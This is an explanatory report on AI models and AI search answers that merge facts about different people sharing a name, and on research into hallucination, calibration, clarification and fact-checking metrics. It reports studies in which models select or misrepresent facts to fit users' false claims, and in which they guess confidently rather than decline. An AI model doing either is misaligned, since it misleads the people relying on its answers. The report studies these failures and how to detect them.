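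Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, did only a little better than the same models without those steps. Averaged over all five kinds of request, the reasoning models failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims, depending on the model. For the strongest demands, they failed to challenge 37% to 70%. The researchers also read 240 answers in which two of the models had supported false claims. In 43% of those answers, the model had selected or misrepresented facts to fit the claim.

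These models worked without a search tool, and being told to write an article pushes a model harder than a few search terms do. The type of question also matters. If a question assumes a false claim, a source that contradicts the claim can correct it. "Why did Ruth Calder leave Elverby?" assumes nothing false about the geologist, who did leave, but it takes for granted that some page gives the reason. A search is unlikely to find a page stating that it leaves the reason out.

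In *When Search Agents Should Ask*, Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave search agents multi-step questions with flawed descriptions. Some descriptions were factually wrong, and others fitted several entities. The agents often noticed the factual errors more easily than the ambiguous descriptions. The researchers think this is because retrieved pages contradict a wrong description, while a description that fits two entities produces no conflict, so the agent can follow the first plausible entity it finds.

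This is compatible with the conjecture about unexplained events but doesn't test it. A direct test would pair people whose reasons for leaving a job are unpublished with namesakes or colleagues whose reasons are known, ask why the first group left, and count how often the answer gave the other person's reasons instead. Having a model question every assumption isn't enough either. *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) found that weak checks of assumptions make ordinary question answering worse.

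### When more searching helps

Search can also prevent conflation if it finds a detail that distinguishes the entities. A birth year, an employer or a bracketed label such as "(swimmer)" may be enough. But the question has to give some indication of which entity the user means, and further searching can't supply that.

*InteractComp* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) contains 210 questions, each describing a little-known entity using only features it shares with a similar but popular one. Eight models answered 1% to 8% of the questions correctly from memory and 7% to 10% with a search tool. When the researchers supplied the missing details, accuracy rose to between 41% and 72%.

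The low scores for search are partly due to how the questions were designed. The researchers checked by hand that a web search didn't settle the questions, and revised any that at least two of three test models could answer unaided. The results therefore don't measure how often ordinary searches fail, but they do show that the models could usually identify the right entity once they had the details, and that a search tool did almost nothing to make up for missing details.

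The agents could also ask a simulated user yes/no questions, but they seldom did so effectively. GPT-5 did best of the 17 models, with 13.7% correct. Most of the time it failed because it answered after asking few or no questions. Claude Sonnet 4 more often searched and asked questions but still chose the wrong candidate. Choosing the wrong entity is not itself conflation, but an agent that switches candidates partway through may carry facts about the first one into its answer.

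Tao and colleagues saw a similar pattern in newer models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. They measured how often agents got past the points in a question where they had to deal with one of the flaws. Agents that searched repeatedly and then guessed got past 51.9% of these points, compared with 56.5% for agents that guessed sooner and 93.4% for agents that searched and then asked the simulated user. The small gap between the two guessing groups doesn't prove that extra searching does harm, because the agents chose how long to search and may have searched longest where the question was hardest.

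In the same experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 40.8% of the flawed questions correctly with a search tool and 19.9% without one. With the tool, it answered 81.0% correctly when the questions were free of these flaws. The person who asked about Ruth Calder had also written a clear question, but the service dropped the word "geologist" when it rewrote it.

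## Why is the merged claim stated with confidence?

The answer that merged the two Ruth Calders contained no "perhaps", and the overviews in the Munich case began with an unqualified yes. This may be partly because the model copies the wording of its sources, and news reports and staff pages usually state facts without hedging. But the model could still have declined to answer or asked which person the user meant.

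The wording of an answer is also a poor guide to the probabilities behind it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong and none with any sign of doubt. If the model had given one of the dates a high probability, it would probably have repeated that date.

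### When the name is familiar

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines what makes Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024, answer or decline. When the researchers asked it which sport Michael Batkin plays, it replied that it could find no definitive record of a sports figure with that name. When they removed the chat format and gave it only the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continued with "Pickleball". A model that has only learned to continue text has to name some sport there. Developers teach models to decline, or abstain, in later training.

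To see how the habit works, the researchers approximated part of the model with about 30 million features, patterns of activity that each respond to a recognisable kind of text. They traced which features strengthened or weakened others, then tested the result by changing those features in the real model. The process has three steps:

1. Any question in the chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features, so the default is to decline. A name activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen that default.
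2. If the model recognises the name, "known entity" and "known answer" features become active and suppress both of the other groups.
3. With the default suppressed, the rest of the network supplies an answer.

The name "Michael Jordan" triggers the second step, and the model answers "Basketball". When the researchers activated the "known" features in the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed those features in the question about Jordan, it sometimes answered with words such as "Hypothetical".

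This arrangement can fail when a model recognises a name but lacks the fact needed to answer the question. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a real paper that Karpathy did not write. When asked the same question about Josh Batson, one of the Anthropic researchers, the model said that it couldn't confidently name a paper. Several of the "known" features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer the question about Karpathy too.

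The Karpathy answer is a conflation, because it credits one researcher with other people's work in the same field. It is also the only false answer Lindsey and colleagues traced this way that they hadn't caused themselves. They chose their examples from cases where the method worked, and they estimate that it gives a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they try. Some of their results didn't fit the theory. Activating the "unknown name" features in the question about Jordan did not make the model decline, and most of the other changes had to be very strong to have any effect. Factors other than knowledge can also influence the default. A later update in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's series of such studies, describes how playing the role of a child strengthened an "I don't know" feature even though the model knew the answer.

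In an earlier study, *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. In the middle layers, they found one direction in the model's vectors that was active almost only for known entities and another that was active almost only for unknown ones. A small change to a name could switch which direction was active. "Yellow Submarine" and "Michael Jordan" activated the known direction, while "Turquoise Submarine" and the misspelling "Michael Joordan" activated the unknown one.

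The researchers then changed these signals while the smallest Gemma 2 model answered 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the unknown direction made the model decline nearly every time, and removing that direction from its parameters made it decline much less often. Strengthening the known direction reduced refusals only slightly, so the study is better evidence that unfamiliar names cause refusals than that familiar names cause false answers. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1.

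Ferrando and colleagues found that recognizing a name also affects recall. When they strengthened the known direction, later attention heads, including those that extract attributes, attended more to the name. A familiar name may therefore both weaken the model's default of declining to answer and raise the scores of whatever the model associates with that name.

This could cause errors when people share a name, because neither team describes a step that counts how many people have it. If a model has seen enough text about either Dick Hanley, the name should look familiar, and facts about both men could become available. Neither team tested shared names, so this remains an inference. It also concerns knowledge learned in training, so it doesn't easily explain the Aachen case, where Google's model was presumably writing from retrieved pages. If the doctor's name was unfamiliar to that model,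 its default should have favoured declining to answer, and something in the pages or the question must have outweighed that default.

### Why a guess scores better than "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues argue that the cause lies in how developers train and test models. They begin with the first stage of training. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that would let anyone work them out. They calculate that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The number of facts that appear once matters because it helps estimate how many others are missing from the text altogether. The calculation assumes that the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training text reasonably well. It counts errors of every kind, so it doesn't show whether a wrong birthday belongs to another person or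 to nobody in particular.

Later training could teach the model to admit what it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that tests discourage this, because most of them give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. Suppose a model's best guess at a person's year of death has a 30% chance of being right. The expected score of guessing is

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3.

When a test gives one point for a correct answer and zero for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing raises a model's expected score. On 100 questions where each guess has a 30% chance of being right, a model that always guesses can expect to score 30 points and make 70 false statements. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no false statements but ranks lower because it scores 0.

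A penalty for errors changes the calculation. With a penalty of one point, the same guess has an expected score of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, and declining becomes the better choice. Kalai and colleagues propose that each question state a confidence threshold, t, and that a wrong answer cost t/(1 − t) points. A guess with probability p of being right then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

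which is above zero only when p is greater than t. For the 30% guess, the results are:

| Stated threshold | Penalty for an error | Expected score of guessing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.30 | guess |
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.07 | guess |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.40 | decline |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.80 | decline |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.00 | decline |

(The paper gives a penalty of 2 for the threshold of 0.75, but its own formula gives 3.)

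Of ten widely used tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine marked answers right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade answers on a scale, but under its instructions an admission of ignorance may score lower than a fair answer containing some false statements. A search tool doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a guess still scores better than an admission of ignorance when the search finds nothing.

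The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it only shows which behaviour would score best. Test scores affect a model to the extent that its developers train it for those tests or use the scores to choose between versions, and the paper contains no experiment in which different scoring led to fewer false statements. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk with the same title as the paper he co-wrote, Vempala (2025) claims that later training destroys the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The paper supports a weaker claim, with a comparison reprinted from OpenAI in which GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning and matched it less closely afterwards.

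Developers have also trained models to decline to answer, even though the tests reward guessing. Claude 3.5 Haiku declines by default, and Ferrando and colleagues quote Google's report on Gemma 2, which describes adding training data that encouraged refusals. Scoring is evidently not the only influence on how models answer. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) also says that right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing, but it lists other sources of overconfidence. Fine-tuning often concentrates a model's probability on fewer answers, and training on human ratings rewards answers that sound confident whether or not they are right. If these matter as much as the tests, changing the tests would solve only part of the problem.

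The argument also explains a model's choice between answering and declining better than it explains the tone of its answers. A test that checks only for the right year might well accept "probably 1970", so it wouldn't necessarily discourage hedging. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not cover other ways to express uncertainty, such as hedging, leaving out doubtful details and asking a question.

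They also exclude answers whose correctness depends on something the user left unsaid. In their example, a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and the model answers about mobiles. This would exclude a correct biography of the wrong Dick Hanley, but not the merged biography, which is false whichever man the user meant.

### The question that models seldom ask

When a name is ambiguous, a model can ask which one the user means, but right-or-wrong tests give no credit for asking. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) measured how often ten models asked a clarifying question when given 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, 575 of them ambiguous. They used another model to classify the answers. In a separate test, they asked the same ten models whether each question was ambiguous.

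| Model | Ambiguous questions it called ambiguous | Clear questions it called ambiguous | Asked for clarification on ambiguous questions | The same, with retrieved passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65.2% | 60.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.3% | 49.2% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
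| GPT-4.1 mini | 61.2% | 41.4% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% | 1.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.0% | 63.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

No model asked for clarification on more than one in twenty of the ambiguous questions. Su and Cardie conclude that models often recognise ambiguity but don't show it. The evidence is strong that they don't show it but weaker that they recognise it, because most of the models also called about half or more of the clear questions ambiguous, and Qwen2.5-14B hardly distinguished between the two kinds. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which asked for clarification most often, did so slightly more for the clear questions (5.4%) than for the ambiguous ones.

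Retrieved passages made the models even less likely to ask for clarification. With passages, GPT-4o called 62.4% of the ambiguous questions ambiguous, down from 80.3%, although passages about several entities ought to make an ambiguity easier to see. Su and Cardie suspect that the mere presence of passages signals to a model that the question has an answer. If so, this could help explain the Aachen answer, since a model given articles about a suspension and a trial has plenty of material for a reply.

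These percentages are limited evidence about namesakes. A shared name, as in "Who is Ben Stone?", is only one kind of ambiguity in the collection, and Su and Cardie give no separate rate for it. The models had instructions to answer the question, which may have made them less likely to ask for clarification. A model that doesn't ask may still answer well by covering every person with the name, as GPT-4 did with the two Senator Grundys. The models are also old, but GPT-5 asked too few questions in the InteractComp test, so newer models can have the same tendency.

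People often don't ask for clarification either. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) compares people with language models in a building task where one participant instructs the other. Among references to something earlier in the conversation, it found only one case where a person asked a clarifying question close to the ambiguity. In one example, a human builder misunderstood "the previous one", made the wrong move, corrected it and then asked "like that?" A language model given the same instruction asked which of two things the speaker meant. Guessing works tolerably well for the builders because the other person can see the result and object, but someone reading about a Dick Hanley they don't know can't see the mistake.

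### Are merged claims more certain than invented ones?

A merged claim is made of words that the model associates with the name, so the model might give it a higher probability than an invented claim. No study comparing the two directly was found. A comparison would require sorting false statements by whether they come from a true fact about another entity, and recording the probability the model gave each one.

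The nearest evidence is in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025), which separates errors that depend on what a model has learned about a name from errors that don't. It calls these associated and unassociated hallucinations. Barack Obama's name is closely associated with Chicago, so a model may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" instead of "Honolulu". If the model has learned nothing about a Brenda Johnston, it may give her birthplace as "Portland" merely because the sentence requires a city.

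Researchers gave about 12,300 unfinished sentences to each of two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Whenever a model was wrong, they blocked its attention to the name in the sentence and measured how much the probabilities of the possible next words changed. They counted the error as associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. Llama made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

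Inside the model, associated errors looked much like correct answers. In both, the model concentrated its probability on a few words, while in unassociated errors it spread the probability over many. The researchers tested how well various signals separated errors from correct answers, using a score where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. For Llama, the probability of the answer scored 0.86 on unassociated errors and 0.49 on associated ones. The best classifier trained on the model's internal vectors scored 0.93 and 0.69, respectively. Part of the difference may come from how the researchers sorted the errors. Blocking a name can change the probabilities more when they were concentrated to begin with, so the method may tend to classify confident errors as associated.

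Not every associated error is a conflation, either. "Chicago" belongs to Obama's own life, and the model has only attached it to the wrong event. "Portland" could by chance be the birthplace of another Brenda Johnston. But many conflations should count as associated errors, especially those involving namesakes. For example, both men's dates are linked to the name "Dick Hanley". Karpathy and the ImageNet paper share a field, and his name probably contributed to that answer too. It is therefore reasonable to expect that models often have more internal confidence in merged claims than in pure inventions, at least when the claims come from what the model learned in training. The study offers no evidence about claims that a model merges from retrieved pages.

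*From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) distinguishes "transient" errors, which have low confidence, from "stubborn" ones, which are as confident as true knowledge. It attributes stubborn errors to overfitting, in which the model learns sparse or noisy patterns too closely. This fits poorly with knowledge overshadowing, in which the model applies a common pattern too widely, so confident errors may have more than one cause. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) examines whether a model corrects itself when someone rephrases the question. If the model has learned a fact that is being overshadowed, rephrasing might bring it out, but the paper doesn't separate merged errors from invented ones.

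If merged claims have high internal confidence, a penalty for errors would do little to prevent them. With a confidence threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so a model that gave its merged biography a 90% chance of being right would expect to score 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 and would answer. Training a model to refuse has a similar difficulty. When Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to refuse using examples of unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new cases of that kind, but when they used associated errors, it refused only 33% of new ones.

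## How can the error be found when every fact in it is true?

If a model can be as confident in a merged claim as in a true one, its confidence won't expose the error. Someone has to compare the text with outside sources, but the usual method for long answers misses many merged facts.

### Checking each fact separately

Long answers usually mix true and false statements, so marking a whole answer right or wrong is too crude. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, found that even a single ChatGPT sentence contained 4.4 pieces of information on average. They therefore split a text into atomic facts, check each one against a source such as Wikipedia, and calculate the share that the source supports:

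FActScore(y) = (1/|A|) × Σ [C supports a].

y is the text, A is its list of atomic facts, and C is the source. The bracket equals 1 if the source supports fact a and 0 if it doesn't, and the sum runs over all the facts. A biography with 15 supported facts out of 20 scores 75%. A model's score is the average over all the biographies it wrote, excluding refusals.

Fact-checkers who applied this method to biographies of 183 people gave ChatGPT a score of 58.3% and PerplexityAI, an AI search service, 71.5%. Language models can also do the splitting and checking, which makes the method cheap. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) still describes it as the dominant approach.

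The formula assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts are equally important, and that the information in the source doesn't conflict or overlap. Shared names break the last assumption. Wikipedia has one Dick Hanley who died in 1970 and another who died in 2022. Once a checker splits a biography into facts such as "Dick Hanley died in 1970", the fact alone doesn't show which article to check it against. If support from any article counts, a merged biography can score 100% because each fact in it is supported by one article or another.

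A stricter checker could accept only facts found in the subject's own article. Min and colleagues' fact-checkers seem to have leaned this way, and they wrongly rejected one fact about Zamfir Arbore because it was in a Wikipedia article other than his. But this method requires knowing in advance whom the text is about, and a request for a biography of "Dick Hanley" doesn't show which Dick Hanley is meant.

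### Checking the facts together

Chiang and Lee's D-FActScore works out from the text itself which facts belong together. It has four steps:

1. Split the text into atomic facts, as before.
2. Group the facts that a reader without outside knowledge would take to be about one individual. Only the wording of the text matters here.
3. Link each group to one real entity, choosing the one whose article supports the largest share of the group's facts.
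4. Check every fact in the group against that article alone.

The score is again the share of supported facts:

D-FActScore(y) = (1/|A|) × Σᵢ Σ [Cᵢ supports a].

The inner sum covers the facts in group i, and Cᵢ is the article linked to that group.

FActScore and D-FActScore differ for the biography of John Hemming, which gives a historian another man's school and a third man's physics degree. Every fact is supported by one of the three men's articles, so the FActScore is 100%. But a reader sees only one man, so D-FActScore puts all the facts in one group and counts only support from the historian's article, which covers most of them. The facts from the other two articles fail, and the D-FActScore is 71%. For a biography with 21 facts, the average in this set, that would mean 15 were supported.

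The biography of the two men called Joseph F. Smith scores 87% on both measures. A reader can tell the men apart, so each has his own group and article. If the checker had used only the church president's article, it would have rejected everything about the politician.

D-FActScore measures the share of a text's facts that fit one person, and it gives every fact equal weight regardless of how much harm an error does. A biography with 19 correct facts and another man's criminal conviction would score 95%. The person the facts fit also needn't be the one the user meant, so an accurate biography of the wrong Dick Hanley would score 100%.

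### What the AmbigBio test found

To see how far the two scores diverge, Chiang and Lee built AmbigBio, a set of 500 shared names from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages. Each name belongs to 4.6 people on average, and the five passages that the models received for a name covered about 2.2 of them.

Three freelance fact-checkers marked 300 of the resulting biographies, 100 from each of three models. They could consult the Wikipedia articles on everyone with the same name. The last column gives the score that software assigned to the same biographies.

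| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | Individuals a reader would see | People the facts came from | D-FActScore by software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-13b-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% | 1.0 | 1.7 | 86.4% |
| Tulu-v2-13b | 91.9% | 83.2% | 1.3 | 1.7 | 88.5% |
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% | 2.2 | 2.3 | 96.3% |

Llama's score fell by 16.4 percentage points, Tulu's by 8.7 and ChatGPT's by 6.2. The two columns about people suggest that Llama's fell most because it almost always wrote what looked like one person's life, although its facts came from 1.7 people on average. ChatGPT usually wrote about two people and made clear that they were different people.

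The choice of score also changes the ranking of the two open models. Llama does better than Tulu on FActScore because it copies sentences from the passages more accurately, but Tulu does better on D-FActScore because it is better at distinguishing between people.

The size of these gaps is uncertain. Two people marked the same text for only 10 biographies per model, and they agreed on 74.4% of the facts for Llama and about 85% for the other models. They agreed more often, 90% to 100% of the time, on how many people a text seemed to describe. Conflation may also not explain all of the gap, because D-FActScore rejects a fact that is true of the right person but missing from that person's article.

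The software ranked the models in the same order as the human fact-checkers but was more lenient. For Llama, the gap between its FActScore and D-FActScore was only 8.9 points, little more than half the gap people found. It counted nearly the same number of individuals per text as they did, so the leniency probably comes from the later steps. Min and colleagues had already noticed that when ChatGPT checks facts, it errs mostly by accepting unsupported ones.

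Chiang and Lee then used the software on all 500 names. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama scored 86.4%, hardly better than the 13-billion version's 86.0%. All of these models date from 2023, and nobody seems to have published D-FActScore results for current models.

### What later methods do about shared names

However, researchers have reused the marked biographies. Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, argue that an atomic fact can be too small to check. An article about the wrong Ann Jansson could support the claim "Ann Jansson won a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships". They rewrite the claim to begin "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer", so that an article about someone else no longer supports it.

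Gunjal and Durrett add only enough description to identify the person, because extra details make the claim harder to support. If the claim also included the footballer's date of birth and her club, an article about the right woman that left out the date would no longer fully support it. They first prompt GPT-4 Turbo to check whether several people share the name and to list what distinguishes them, such as a profession or birth year. Because the method relies on what the model learned in training, it could miss little-known namesakes.

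The test used 726 facts from the AmbigBio biographies, with a small language model as the checker. A decision counted as correct only if it matched the human label and, for a supported fact, rested on the right person's article. Accuracy rose from 68.7% with plain atomic facts to 74.7% with the added descriptions. On the facts that people had marked as unsupported, it rose from 22.4% to 38.8%, so the checker still accepted about six in ten of them.

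Other tests avoid the problem by deciding in advance which person is meant. *It's All Training* (2026) asks models about 500 subjects chosen from Wikipedia and checks each fact against that subject's article. A checker that follows the article should therefore mark a namesake's death year as unsupported. This works when researchers choose the subjects, but not when a user asks about an ambiguous name.

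Relying on one article can also leave true claims unsupported. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) checks the same biographies against a web search and against the subject's Wikipedia article. Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the claims that the web search supported, and scores for methods that produce long answers fell by about 20 points. Most of the missing claims may be true details that Wikipedia leaves out. Some could be facts about another person with the same name that the web search accepted, but the comparison can't distinguish between the two.

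The newest methods mainly address other kinds of lost context. Liu and colleagues store a claim as a subject, a relation and an object, and attach conditions such as a date or place. For example, the claim that France has a population of 64.5 million would have "2026" as a condition. If only the year is wrong, the claim can still get partial credit. On 157 ChatGPT biographies, the resulting scores correlated with human scores at about 0.9.

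But Liu and colleagues also used only the subject's own Wikipedia article as evidence, so their biography test couldn't reveal confusion between people with the same name. Their rules turn a general description of a person into a separate fact. "Dick Hanley, a swimmer, died in 1970" would probably be split into one fact that he was a swimmer and another that he died in 1970, so the claim about his death would again lack the word that identifies him, "swimmer".

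### Why correct citations don't settle the matter

Citations show readers where to check a claim, but researchers usually score these one sentence at a time also. A measure called citation recall counts a sentence if it has at least one citation and the cited passages support it. A merged biography could therefore get a perfect score, although Chiang and Lee's models scored only 55% to 73%.

The mere presence of a citation is an even weaker sign of accuracy. When Min and colleagues examined PerplexityAI in 2023, 36.0% of the supported sentences had citations, and so did 37.6% of the unsupported ones.

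A program that looked for the victim's name in the linked articles would have caught the errors in Aachen and Munich. That check can't help with namesakes, because both articles contain the name "Dick Hanley".

A citation checker that reads the institute's page and the newspaper extract together could also accept the false answer about Ruth Calder, because each claim appears in one of them. To find the error, it would have to check whether both sources are about the same woman.

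### Automatic detectors

Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describe a detector called EAEV. It looks for names, numbers and noun phrases in an answer that the retrieved text doesn't support. For each one, it selects the most relevant extract and makes three comparisons:

- how closely the wording matches, with full marks if one text contains the other
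- how similar the meanings are, according to an embedding model
- what share of the numbers in the two texts they have in common.

The method also looks for contradictions and repeats the comparisons after small changes, such as removing the strongest extract or the punctuation. A match that disappears after such a change counts as less reliable. The researchers use the results to train a language model that does the final detection by marking unsupported items.

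The tests of EAEV covered general questions, questions that require several documents, and questions about car manuals. The main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen faulty answer as riskier than a randomly chosen correct one. Random guessing would score 50%. EAEV averaged 79.6% to 87.6%, depending on the model trained, two to three points better than the best existing method.

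Jia and colleagues didn't design these tests to catch errors caused by shared names, and the comparisons seem poorly suited to them. "Dick Hanley", "1936" and "1970" all appear in the retrieved passages, so each would match. The comparisons don't check whether the extracts for the two dates are about the same man. EAEV also combines the results for mentions with the same spelling, so it would treat both Hanleys as one entity. Removing the strongest extract might weaken the match for "1970", but it would also weaken the match for any true fact with only one source. The method has a better chance of catching the error in the Aachen answer if none of the retrieved pages named the doctor, because his name would then have no match.

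A second approach needs no sources and looks for words to which a model assigns a low probability. Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues tested it in *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* (2025). They built a dataset, HalluEntity, from 157 of the ChatGPT biographies in the FActScore study. They divided the text into 18,785 short units, such as a date or a place name, and used the existing fact labels to mark each unit as right or wrong. About 15% were wrong.

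They then had 17 other models compute how likely each unit was and compared five methods of turning these probabilities into warnings. With Llama3-8B, the three methods that relied most on individual words had an AUROC of 0.57, barely better than chance. The best method, Focus, which scored 0.78, concentrates on names and other keywords, gives more weight to rare words, and counts uncertainty about earlier words toward later ones. At the setting that best balanced misses against false alarms, it found 66% of the wrong units, but 62% of its warnings were about correct ones.

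All five methods did worst on biographies with few errors, which would include one with a single misplaced date. Merged facts may be especially hard for these methods to detect because a namesake's death year can be a likely continuation of the name. HalluEntity can't test this well because its labels don't distinguish merged facts from invented ones. The labels also come from checking atomic facts separately, so some merged facts could have been labeled correct.

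### How a reader can check an answer

A reader can do a version of D-FActScore by hand. This differs from ordinary fact-checking mainly because the reader also has to compare the sources with each other.

1. Read the answer without looking anything up, and note how many people or companies it seems to describe.
2. List its claims, including any link between them, such as "after" or "because".
3. Find the page behind each claim. If the relevant passage contains only "she" or a surname, read back to where the page introduces her.
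4. Write down how each page identifies its subject: full name, occupation, employer, places and dates.
5. Compare these details across the pages. A conflict suggests that the answer has merged two entities.
6. Search for the name with the occupation, and without any accusation from the original question, to see who else has it.

For the answer about Ruth Calder, the notes would look like this:

| Claim | Page | How the page identifies the person |
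|---|---|---|
| She left the Elverby Institute in June 2021 | Institute's news page | Ruth Calder, head of geology |
| She left after an audit found money missing | Local newspaper | Ruth Calder, the council's finance director |
| She studies glaciers in northern Norway | University profile | Calder, there since autumn 2021 |

The Ruth Calder in the newspaper has a different occupation and employer from the geologist, so the claim about the audit should be removed. The university profile matches the geologist's field and is dated soon after she left, but that doesn't prove the profile is hers, especially since the page gives only a surname. A full name and a list of previous jobs that includes the Elverby Institute would be much stronger evidence.

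Chiang and Lee suggest a similar test for people without a Wikipedia article. A professional profile and a list of publications probably belong to the same person if one links to the other or both connect to the same personal website. Without such a link, a reader may not be able to tell whether they do.

A page that doesn't name its subject needs the same caution. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025), which examines the data researchers use to test fact-checking programs, classes a case as ambiguous if the statement has a person's full name and the document doesn't. This rule makes sense for newspaper reports about an unnamed professor, because a report can be accurate without showing who the professor is.

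This procedure takes time. Chiang and Lee's fact-checkers needed three to five minutes per biography, even with the relevant articles and a prepared list of facts. A reader of an AI search answer has to find the pages first, and some claims may have no link.

Few people open the sources of an AI summary. Pew Research found a 1% click rate for links inside these summaries. At that rate, a thousand searches that returned the false answer about Ruth Calder would lead to about ten clicks on its sources. Someone who opened only the institute's page would find that she did leave in June 2021, and might reasonably assume that the rest was also true.

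## How often does it happen?

Few readers open the sources, so most merged facts in AI answers will go unnoticed. To estimate how many there are, we need to know how often AI answers are wrong for any reason and what share of those errors come from merging facts. Several organisations have measured the overall error rate, though on questions unlike those people usually ask. Figures for the share caused by merging are much harder to find. Tests on shared names provide a third number, but they cover only a small part of what people ask.

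### Errors of any kind

For the New York Times, an AI start-up called Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews on 4,326 searches in October 2025 and again in February 2026. The Times article, reprinted in the Miami Herald as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, reports that 85% of the overviews were correct in October, when Google used Gemini 2 for the most complex questions, and 91% in February, with Gemini 3. But 56% of the correct answers in February linked to pages that did not fully support them, up from 37% in October.

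The questions came from SimpleQA, an OpenAI test. Ortiz (2026) explains in *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* that each question needed one indisputable answer that would not change over time, and had to make GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 hallucinate. The questions are therefore probably harder than most searches. They probably also include few names shared by several people, because a question like "When did Dick Hanley die?" has two correct answers and so would not qualify.

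GPT-5 compared each overview with the expected answer, though elsewhere in the same account Oumi names GPT-4 as the judge of correctness. Oumi's own model, HallOumi++, checked each claim against the linked text. People checked small samples of these judgments. In one sample of 25 accurate overviews, HallOumi++ produced no false positives and about 3% false negatives. Oumi analysed only searches where every link led to a specific piece of text that it could find on the page, so the percentages may rest on fewer than 4,326 answers.

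Google objected that one AI had graded another, that SimpleQA contains wrong answers, and that its questions don't reflect what people search for. The hand checks partly answer the first objection, but 25 overviews is a small sample. Oumi replies to the second that Gemini models score within about three percentage points of each other on SimpleQA and on Google's corrected version, which keeps about a quarter of the questions. The last objection is the hardest to answer. Maarten Sap, a language researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told Ortiz that it was "somewhat valid", though he also thought outside tests were essential. In Google's own tests of Gemini 3 without a search engine, 28% of the model's information was incorrect. The company says AI Overviews are more accurate than that, which is consistent with Oumi's 9%.

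The New York Times article also gives a figure of tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. Five trillion searches a year is about 570 million an hour, and 9% of that is about 51 million. This assumes that every search produces an overview and that people's searches resemble SimpleQA questions. Ortiz points out that many searches produce no overview, so the total is too uncertain to be very useful.

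The 56% figure also needs to be read with caution, because Oumi assumed that Gemini had seen only the pieces of text it linked to, along with their titles and addresses. Oumi acknowledges that the system may have used other text. A claim without support in the linked text can still be true and come from a real source, but the lack of support makes an answer harder to check by hand. By Oumi's count, only 39% of the February overviews were both correct and fully supported.

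Answers about news seem to be worse. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries had journalists grade answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. The EBU and BBC report that 45% had at least one significant problem. Sourcing was the most common cause, at 31%, and much of that was due to Gemini, which had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with under 25% for each of the others. The Sofia Globe, reporting on the findings in *Study*, adds that 20% of the answers had major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information.

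An answer with the right date and no source could fail the journalists' test and pass Oumi's, so the 45% and 9% figures aren't comparable. The 20% figure is closer in meaning to the 9%, but the journalists graded everything in an answer, and news changes faster than the facts in SimpleQA.

### What share of the errors are conflations?

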